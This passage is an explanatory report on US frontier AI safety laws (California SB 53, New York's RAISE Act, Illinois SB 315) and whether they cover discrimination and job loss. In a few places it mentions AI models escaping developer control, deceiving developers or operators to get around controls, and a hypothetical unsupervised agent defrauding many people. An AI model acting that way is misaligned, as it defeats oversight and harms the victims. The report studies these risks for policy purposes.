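# Should frontier AI safety laws also cover discrimination and job displacement?

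## What is the dispute about?

The dispute is over whether frontier AI safety laws, which bind the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models and deal only with disasters, should also cover discrimination and job loss. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York has the RAISE Act, and the Illinois legislature passed another in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares all three. These laws do not help a job applicant whom software rejects because of her race, or a clerk whose employer replaces him with a chatbot. Colorado has a separate law on software that helps make decisions about people, Connecticut now asks employers whether a mass layoff was related to AI, and the European Union put rules for many kinds of AI harm into a single act.

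### Models, developers and deployers

General-purpose AI models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks, from summarising a contract to writing computer code. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts.

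A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues offered regulators an early definition of frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because nobody can reliably predict which new model will be dangerous. They admitted that the definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

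Legislators now use the amount of computation used in training to decide which AI models their rules cover. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (single calculations), counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and it presumes that a model above 10^25 operations needs special rules (Caputo, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025).

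The developer trains and releases a model, and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision. Often more than two companies are involved. Suppose one company trains a language model, a software vendor uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retailer buys the tool to decide whom to interview. Under SB 53, only the company that trained the model has duties, and only if its model crosses the threshold. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the vendor is the "developer" and the retailer is the deployer. The company that trained the model is also a developer if it designs or markets the model for such decisions, but not if someone builds the model into a hiring tool without the company's knowledge. The two states therefore use "developer" for different companies, which often causes confusion in arguments about who should be responsible for what.

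### The three harms

*Catastrophe.* SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Caputo noted in 2025 that even advocates of regulation conceded that harms on this scale had not yet happened. The nearest thing to a concrete case is a precaution that several companies took in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

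*Discrimination.* Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats a legally protected group differently or produces worse outcomes for it. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real*, a 2024 essay by a Wharton School professor on an earlier California bill, gives the example of a drugstore that installs off-the-shelf facial recognition to catch shoplifters. If the software mistakes innocent customers of one race for thieves more often than those of other races, the store has a discrimination problem. That problem has nothing to do with bioweapons, and the software may use a small, old model that no frontier law would cover.

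*Job displacement* includes both existing jobs lost because AI does the work and hiring that would otherwise have happened, which may include a graduate's first job as a writer. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages considerably.

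Job displacement differs from the other harms because a model that displaces a writer is working as its developer intended, whereas one that helps make a weapon or misjudges a face has malfunctioned or been misused. A safety test may therefore reveal no fault, and a court may have no wrongdoer to punish. A legislator who wants a safety law to cover job displacement first has to decide what to require of the company.

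### What "scope" means

People on all sides talk about a law's scope as if it were one dial running from narrow to broad. It bundles at least four choices:

- which harms the law covers;
- which actors it binds;
- where it applies in the chain that runs from training a model, through release, to its use in a particular decision;
- which duties it imposes.

Some legal duties are much more demanding than others. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information, and a testing duty requires it to look for problems. A duty of care requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, while liability requires it to pay when harm occurs.

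Lawmakers can change the harms a law covers, the actors it binds or the duties it imposes without changing the other two. Adding "discrimination" to SB 53 would widen the harms it covers, but a retailer that uses a hiring tool would remain outside the law, because SB 53 binds only frontier developers. Colorado changed the duties while addressing much the same harm. Its 2024 act required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the 2026 act that replaced it drops that requirement, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. A single bill can also bind different actors for different harms. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the US House of Representatives released in 2026, would set safety rules for frontier developers and separately require employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor.

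The table compares three laws on the four choices. The Colorado column follows the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The European column draws on Caputo and on Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| | Frontier safety law: California SB 53 (2025) | Automated-decision law: Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Broad AI law: EU AI Act (2024) |
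|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Catastrophic risk only | Adverse decisions about a person's access to work, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits | Large-scale harm from the most capable models, and harm from AI in sensitive uses such as access to education |
| Actors | Frontier developers; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Developers and deployers of software that materially influences such decisions | Providers (roughly, developers), deployers, importers and distributors |
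| Point in the chain | Training, internal use and release of the model | Sale of the tool and its use in a decision | Both the model and its uses |
| Duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on risks and serious incidents | Document the tool; notify people; explain adverse outcomes; offer correction of data and human review | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; meet further requirements in high-risk uses |

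Neither American law in the table deals with job displacement. Colorado's law covers software that helps an employer choose between applicants, but not the employer's decision to eliminate the job.

### Three positions

Some people want to keep frontier laws narrow. Their strongest argument is that only a handful of companies can build a model that might contribute to mass death, so a short law aimed at those companies can guard against an irreversible harm while leaving everyone else alone. The California legislature made a version of this argument in the findings of SB 53, where it wrote of alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

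Others want one law for all the harms. They can argue that the same model may help a terrorist, misjudge an applicant and replace a clerk, so a statute should cover the model from training through use and leave no gap that lets each company blame another. The EU AI Act is the main working example, though even it has separate rules for the most capable models and for sensitive uses.

A third camp would pass separate laws for the different harms, arguing that they need different remedies from different companies and that none should be neglected. The Wharton essay takes this view of catastrophe and discrimination. Its author distinguishes "AI Safety", which concerns potential catastrophes from the most powerful systems, from "AI Governance", which concerns the ordinary care that everyone who builds or uses AI should take, and concludes that "both are needed". Anderljung and colleagues made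 a similar argument in 2023, writing that frontier regulation should be one part of a broader set of policies and that governments should also urgently address the risks of existing systems.

People who want narrow frontier laws and people who want separate laws can therefore support the same frontier bill. They disagree about what else the legislature should pass and whether it has to do so at the same time. Much of the argument about SB 53 and similar bills is about measures those bills don't contain.

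Caputo observes that legislators often add frontier rules to existing sectoral rules, in areas such as housing and consumer protection, that address bias and exploitation. This lets each regulator stick to what it knows best. But the case for a narrow frontier law then depends on the sectoral rules, which offer less protection than they seemed to in 2024. The EU has postponed its rules for many high-risk uses of AI, including Euronews (2025)'s examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. Colorado removed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. Older discrimination law still applies there, and the state's new act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under that older law.

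### How scientific reviews classify the harms

If frontier models had nothing to do with bias or jobs, the case for a narrow law would be easy. The scientific reviews do not support that. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its first full edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

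- malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- malfunctions, which included unreliable answers, bias and loss of human control;
- systemic risks, which included labour market disruption, privacy violations and environmental damage.

Bias was therefore in the same group as loss of control. The 2025 edition also listed bias among the already well-established harms, and found that no combination of techniques could fully resolve it. It listed large-scale labour effects among the risks for which evidence was still emerging.

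The 2026 edition keeps the three groups, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note in a footnote that the previous edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bias no longer has its own section, though labour market impacts still do. They say they narrowed the scope because careful analysis is most useful where scientific understanding is most limited, and because other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, are looking at the broader social effects.

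Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still name inequality from biased outputs among the safety risks of frontier AI, next to cyberattacks, so the change should not be read as a finding that frontier models have stopped being biased. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses incident records that the OECD collected up to August 2026, lists harms to rights alongside harms to physical safety and economic assets, although the OECD's monitor tracks AI incidents in general and not only those involving frontier models. The 2026 edition does show, however, that experts can accept that bias is a real risk and still decide to study the frontier separately. Neither edition recommends a particular law, so neither settles what a statute should cover.

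The International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Act use "systemic risk" differently. In the report, systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and job losses are a leading example. In the Act, the term means large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. So quoting the report doesn't show that the EU's systemic-risk rules must cover unemployment.

### Turning points, 2024 to 2026

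- May 2024: Colorado's governor signs the state's first AI act, later the target of a federal lawsuit, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) recounts.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, with its obligations to follow in stages.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which Caputo describes as the main US framework for frontier AI.
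- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, the Future of Privacy Forum reports.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- 19 November 2025: The European Commission proposes to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.
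- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appears, without a section on bias.
- 14 May 2026: Colorado's governor signs SB 26-189, which replaces the 2024 act and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- June 2026: The Great American AI Act draft draws opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports.
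- 24 July 2026: The EU publishes the delay as law; AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's guide, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for many high-risk uses.
- September 2026: Senate negotiators seek a duty of care for AI firms, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

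## How do frontier safety laws leave out bias and job loss?

California's SB 53 leaves out discrimination and job loss through its definition of "catastrophic risk" rather than an explicit exemption. Almost all of the law's duties depend on that definition. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same one.

Under the text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm is large enough and comes from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", where "the following" is a short list of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*, obscures the second requirement by presenting the size of the harm and the kinds of conduct as alternatives. On that reading, any $1 billion loss would count, perhaps including lost wages.

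### The definition, clause by clause

SB 53's definition begins with a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". This clause excludes hiring tools built on small models, but not those that run on a frontier model. In SB 53, "deploy" means making the model available to others, so harm that a customer does with the model can result from the developer's deployment.

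SB 53 also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". It defines neither word, but the requirement does little to exclude bias or job loss. Biased output is about as foreseeable as any harm from AI, and job loss is foreseeable because saving labour is one reason companies buy AI.

SB 53's 50-person threshold counts only deaths and serious injuries. The law does not define "serious injury," but the phrase ordinarily means bodily harm, which does not include losing a job or a fair chance at one. Discrimination and unemployment can therefore qualify under the law only as financial losses.

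The financial threshold is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which is broad enough to cover a power station or the money in a bank account. Future wages fit this definition less easily. A worker owns the pay she has earned, but she usually has no right to next year's salary, because most American employers can dismiss staff at will. Someone on a fixed-term contract has a better argument that her future pay is property, because a contractual right to payment can be intangible property.

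Under a separate section, a fall in the value of equity, such as shares, does not count as property damage. Without this exemption, a new model that cut a competitor's market value by $1 billion might have met the financial threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the exemption among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Lawyers could use the exemption to argue either way about wages. The legislature excluded one kind of financial loss by name, which suggests that it left others in, but it also plainly did not want ordinary market disruption to count as a catastrophe.

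All of the harm must come from a "single incident", another term that SB 53 leaves undefined. This clause excludes harm that accumulates, as harm from bias and job displacement usually does, because employers reject applicants one at a time and cut jobs company by company. The clause could exclude other harms too. If a model's bad medical advice killed 60 patients in different hospitals over a year, the developer could argue that these were 60 incidents.

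SB 53's list of conduct is the biggest obstacle to covering discrimination and job loss. It includes only weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks, escape from control and four crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft), with no catch-all for similar harms. Discrimination in hiring is ordinarily a civil wrong, not one of the four crimes, and replacing a worker with software is generally lawful. A model that ranks applicants unfairly or does a clerk's job is also usually under its user's control. A legislature could therefore cut the threshold to one person or one dollar without bringing either harm into the law. To include them, it would have to lengthen the list, recognise harms other than injury and property damage, and rewrite the single-incident rule.

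Three other exclusions in SB 53 matter less for bias and job loss. The law does not cover risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, or from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion would help a developer whose model plays a minor part in a vendor's hiring tool, but such a tool falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk anyway.

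### The duties that depend on the definition

SB 53's main duty applies only to large frontier developers, which must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and lists ten subjects for it, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds). Bias and employment are not among the ten. A company could add a chapter on bias, but breaking a promise in it would arguably not violate SB 53, because the legal definition of a framework covers only catastrophic risk.

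SB 53's transparency report is a partial exception, because its basic contents are not tied to catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. If a developer forbids customers to use its model for hiring, the report must disclose that, but SB 53 does not require the developer to adopt such a restriction or to test for bias. Large developers must also include summaries, which cover only their assessments of catastrophic risk.

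California's incident reporting rules do not cover a pattern of racist rejections. Developers must report any death or bodily injury that results from theft of the model weights or loss of control of the model, even if the harm falls below the 50-person threshold. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and some cases in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

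SB 53's whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers them when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's other rules. It does not protect an engineer who reports that a model marks down women's CVs. SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that may still protect her if she reasonably believes she is reporting a legal violation.

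SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so complying with it is no defence to a discrimination claim. The only local rules it overrides are those adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Because it defines that risk narrowly, SB 53 leaves California cities free to regulate biased hiring tools.

Routine updating will not widen the definition of "catastrophic risk" either. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this yearly review does not cover "catastrophic risk".

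### Four cases

Suppose a frontier model gives expert help to someone who makes and releases a pathogen that kills 60 people. Biological weapons are on SB 53's list, the deaths exceed its threshold of 50, and one release is plausibly one incident. If the risk was foreseeable, it belonged in the developer's framework, and the deaths are a reportable incident. The result changes if the model only repeated what a textbook already explains in much the same form. Even when the harm fits the definition, SB 53 does not require the developer to compensate the victims. It imposes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation on large developers that fail to publish or report what the law requires, or to follow their own frameworks.

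*A screening tool wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants.* Assume that the tool runs on a frontier model, since otherwise it would not be covered. Nobody dies or is physically injured. If each applicant lost more than $10,000 in pay, the total would pass $1 billion, but they never had the jobs, so it is hard to call the pay their property. It is also hard to call rejections by many employers over many months a single incident. Even if a court accepted that the pay was property and the rejections were one incident, rejecting applicants is not on the list, no matter how many are rejected.

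If automation ended 200,000 jobs paying $60,000 a year each, the workers would lose $12 billion in annual wages, twelve times the financial threshold. These losses are future income, and they normally build up through separate decisions by many employers. One employer could meet the single-incident test by dismissing all 200,000 people on the same morning, but the case would still fail because doing someone's job is not listed conduct.

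Suppose an unsupervised AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, tricks 100,000 people into sending $12,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Money is property, and the law's list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining property by lying. Whether the law covers this fraud depends on whether it counts as one incident or as 100,000 incidents of $12,000.

There is a good case for counting the scheme as one incident, because a single agent carried it out and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. If each victim were a separate incident, the law's inclusion of theft would matter only for enormous thefts from one victim, such as a bank. But the word "single" has to exclude something, and the developer would point out that each victim sent a separate payment after a separate lie. The more natural reading is that one coordinated campaign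 is one incident. The case for a single incident is weaker if a thousand unconnected criminals took the money, each running a copy of the same model.

To be on the list, the theft must also happen without meaningful human supervision of the agent. If the fraudster had read and approved each message, the theft would not be on the list, even though the victims would have lost the same money.

### New York and Illinois

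New York's original RAISE Act would have treated two of these cases differently. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". Sixty deaths would not have met the casualty threshold unless at least 40 other people were seriously injured. The developer might still have had to report the deaths, because reportable incidents included unauthorised use of a model if that use showed an increased risk of critical harm.

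The fraud would have counted more easily under the original, which had no single-incident test. The original also had a longer list of conduct, which included any crime in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the model acted without meaningful human intervention. If a human criminal inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and the criminal's conduct had to be foreseeable and preventable. The biased screening tool and the lost jobs would still not have counted, since neither ordinarily involves a crime.

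Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected in her memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copy California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident test and the equity exclusion (New York State Senate, 2026).

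The amendment broadened the law by lowering the number of victims required, but narrowed it in most other ways. New York dropped the long list of crimes and stopped covering smaller models trained on the output of frontier ones. It also removed a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, arguably a bigger loss than any change to the definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original as also having an annual audit and whistleblower protections, but the bill Hochul signed contains neither.

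New York left one possible route to a wider law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements that help "safety and transparency". An ambitious regulator might try to ask about bias, but would have to show that the request fits the purpose of an act whose findings concern catastrophic risks, so the attempt would invite a lawsuit.

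Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in California and New York. All four cases therefore have the same results as in California, and the fraud case raises the same question about a single incident.

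Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, large developers must give an auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, which concern catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass even if its model discriminated badly.

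The table sets out the differences, using the text of each law.

| | RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding equity value | More than $1 billion, excluding equity value |
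| Single incident required | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation, then later ones | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |

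The Legal Examiner describes real disputes that fall outside the incident-reporting duty in Illinois's new act. In one lawsuit, brought under existing discrimination and labour law, plaintiffs allege that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off, and that the software disproportionately picked people who had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Even if the allegations are true, the act would not require anyone to report what happened.

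Illinois also goes further than California in restricting local governments. It makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", without limiting this to catastrophic risk. Chicago could probably still regulate how employers use hiring software. But if it tried to require frontier developers to test their models for bias, the developers could argue that the state had taken away the city's power to do so, even though the state law has no rule on bias.

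### A federal bill that names labour markets

On 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a much wider definition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) uses the same computing threshold as California. Its central term, "adverse AI incident", includes loss of control, the risk that an adversary will turn AI into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI systems that deceive their operators. It also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

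The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The 200,000 lost jobs could therefore qualify, but this is uncertain because the bill does not define "significant" and the United States has more than 150 million jobs. The bill also joins civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and", which, read literally, requires an erosion of all three at once. Elsewhere the bill lists threats to labour markets and to civil liberties as separate matters for study, so its sponsors probably meant that any one of the three would be enough.

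Discrimination is less clearly included. The bill does not use the word, and "civil liberties" usually refers to freedoms such as speech and privacy. The screening tool might still qualify under the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". If an employer told the tool to ignore race and it did not, that would fit. The definition is so loose that many trivial errors would fit too. The fraud and the pathogen could also count as loss of control if the model broke its developer's rules by helping.

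The bill's duties are much narrower than its list of harms. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill would bar deployment only if a developer failed to cooperate with the programme, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the tests predicted serious harm to employment.

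The bill also does not explain how the department would make that prediction. Testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen and judge the answer, but they cannot test in the same way how many jobs it will eliminate, because that depends on its price and how employers use it. The bill would, however, require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight that covers labour markets and civil liberties as well as catastrophe. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking page from wtfvote.us, lists no later action.

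## What reasons did the drafters give for a narrow scope?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. On a podcast, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), he said he came to the subject after people who worked at AI labs or had founded startups asked him to talk about AI safety, and he went to a series of dinners and salons with them. They worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. Union officials or employment lawyers would probably have raised different concerns with him.

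### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 was already limited to disasters. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, lists the harms it covered:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that, acting by itself, did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
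- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

By June the bill also counted cyberattack damage spread over "multiple related incidents", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). SB 53, Wiener's second bill, has neither that phrase nor the catch-all at the end of the list, so it covered fewer harms than his first. Even the catch-all would have fit biased hiring poorly, since biased hiring does not usually threaten public safety. The spring versions of SB 1047 did prohibit "unlawful discrimination", but only in how developers set prices and gave customers access to their models.

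SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and test it before release. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused serious harm, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

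Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a threshold based on computing power and cost would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", for "critical decision-making" or with sensitive data.

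That last complaint sounds like a request for a law on hiring and lending software, and supporters of broader laws can fairly quote it. But Newsom then objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. On that reading, he thought the bill covered too much, and an exemption for low-risk uses could have satisfied him without any new rule on discrimination. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who interviewed Wiener, called the message "a little muddled" about what the governor wanted next.

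Newsom also relied on other bills to deal with other harms. He wrote that the legislature had sent him proposals that year on risks including deepfakes, privacy and "disruptions in the workforce", but he did not list discrimination. He added that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days.

### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Wiener said that two of its members had opposed SB 1047 and one was more sympathetic. While the group worked, he introduced a first version of SB 53 containing the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

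The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025 and did not endorse a particular bill. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that September, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, sums up the group's approach as "trust, but verify", meaning that developers should disclose how they handle risks so that outsiders can check. After the report came out, Wiener added disclosure and incident reporting to SB 53.

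The report also gave the drafters a test for choosing which harms to cover. It advised policymakers to look at *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied this test in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, arguing that everything on the bill's list of conduct would once have required an expert. For example, a search engine might help someone find out which pathogens are deadliest, but a frontier model could guide them through making a new one.

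The marginal risk test depends on a harm's speed and scale as well as its kind. Bias and job loss seem less likely to pass because employers discriminated and machines replaced workers long before AI. But Wiener himself said that people were nervous about a "very, very rapid destruction of jobs unlike any other past technology". If they are right, job loss passes the test too.

SB 53 addressed only some of the objections in Newsom's veto. He had asked for an expert study, and the bill followed one. He had objected to stringent standards, and SB 53 replaced most of them with a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it. But the bill kept the computing threshold, and its duties still did not depend on whether a customer used the model to screen job applicants or to write birthday cards. Newsom signed it anyway, exactly a year after the veto. He evidently did not require a frontier law to address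 his complaint about high-risk uses, at least once its duties were light enough.

SB 53 includes provisions for workers in its part on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Labour organisations get three of the 14 seats on the body that plans the cluster, and that body's report must consider how to prioritise employing the existing public workforce. These provisions apply only to CalCompute and do not protect people whom AI replaces elsewhere.

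### Other bills for the other harms

The sponsors most often explained that colleagues were handling discrimination and jobs in separate bills. Critics had told Wiener to regulate the uses of AI and leave the models alone. In August 2024, on Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), he replied that the state should do both, that the two were "not mutually exclusive", and that the legislature was already considering a major bill on algorithmic discrimination. He added that some of the same critics also opposed the bills on uses. By October 2025 he was describing SB 53 as a law about catastrophic risk, and naming discrimination, job destruction and chatbots that harm children's mental health as other public concerns.

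Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave the same reason. During the Assembly debate, a colleague asked whether the bill might punish someone whose spreadsheet sorted names in a way that disadvantaged an ethnic group. Bores answered that the bill had no clauses on bias or discrimination, and that these were real problems but the subject of other legislation. He told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, 2025) that he had his own bills on deepfakes and data transparency, and that colleagues had bills on the workforce.

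Bores addressed discrimination and job displacement in other proposals of his own. City & State (2025) reported that he had introduced more than half a dozen AI bills, including the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, which was aimed at discrimination by algorithms and was then in committee. As a candidate for Congress, he published a plan that covers frontier safety and jobs together. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reports that he wants independent testing of powerful models, company reports on AI-related job changes, and an "AI dividend" paid for by taxing large AI companies.

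What happened to the other bills weakens this reason. California's discrimination bill in 2024 was AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* compared it to Colorado's new law and contrasted it with Wiener's bill on public safety. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that amendments had narrowed AB 2930 to employment, removing financial services, health care and housing. Even the narrowed bill never reached the governor.

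Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems in employment decisions, and would have barred them from relying on such a system alone to discipline or dismiss someone. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, two weeks after signing SB 53. He objected that it imposed unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even innocuous tools. In 2024 he had faulted Wiener's bill for ignoring critical decisions, which SB 7 addressed. SB 7 would have done little about job displacement, because it regulated how software manages workers. An employer could still have replaced them with software as long as a person made the decision.

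New York is a closer comparison because its Senate passed two AI bills on the same day, 12 June 2025. One was the RAISE Act. The other would have required independent audits of AI systems and let people request human review of decisions about them in areas such as employment and education. Only RAISE passed the Assembly, while the other bill went to the Rules Committee and never received a floor vote (*As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*).

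In both states, the frontier bill became law but its companions did not. This does not show that the frontier bills caused the others to fail, or that the others would have survived as part of a larger bill. New York also already had some protections, including a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring tools. But a sponsor who leaves a harm to another bill is predicting that it will pass, and these predictions were mostly wrong.

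In 2024, San Francisco journalist Tim Redmond complained in 48 Hills' *Wiener wants to regulate AI* that SB 1047 ignored at least 500,000 Californians who drove for a living and might lose their work to AI within five or ten years. He called the bill's safety rules practical. He asked Senator Wiener's office whether the senator had considered higher taxes on AI profits to help displaced workers, but got no reply.

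Redmond's complaint is a fair criticism of the state's priorities but a weaker criticism of the bill, because a tax has little in common with a safety protocol. Adding a tax would also have made the bill harder to pass, since California's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house to raise one.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

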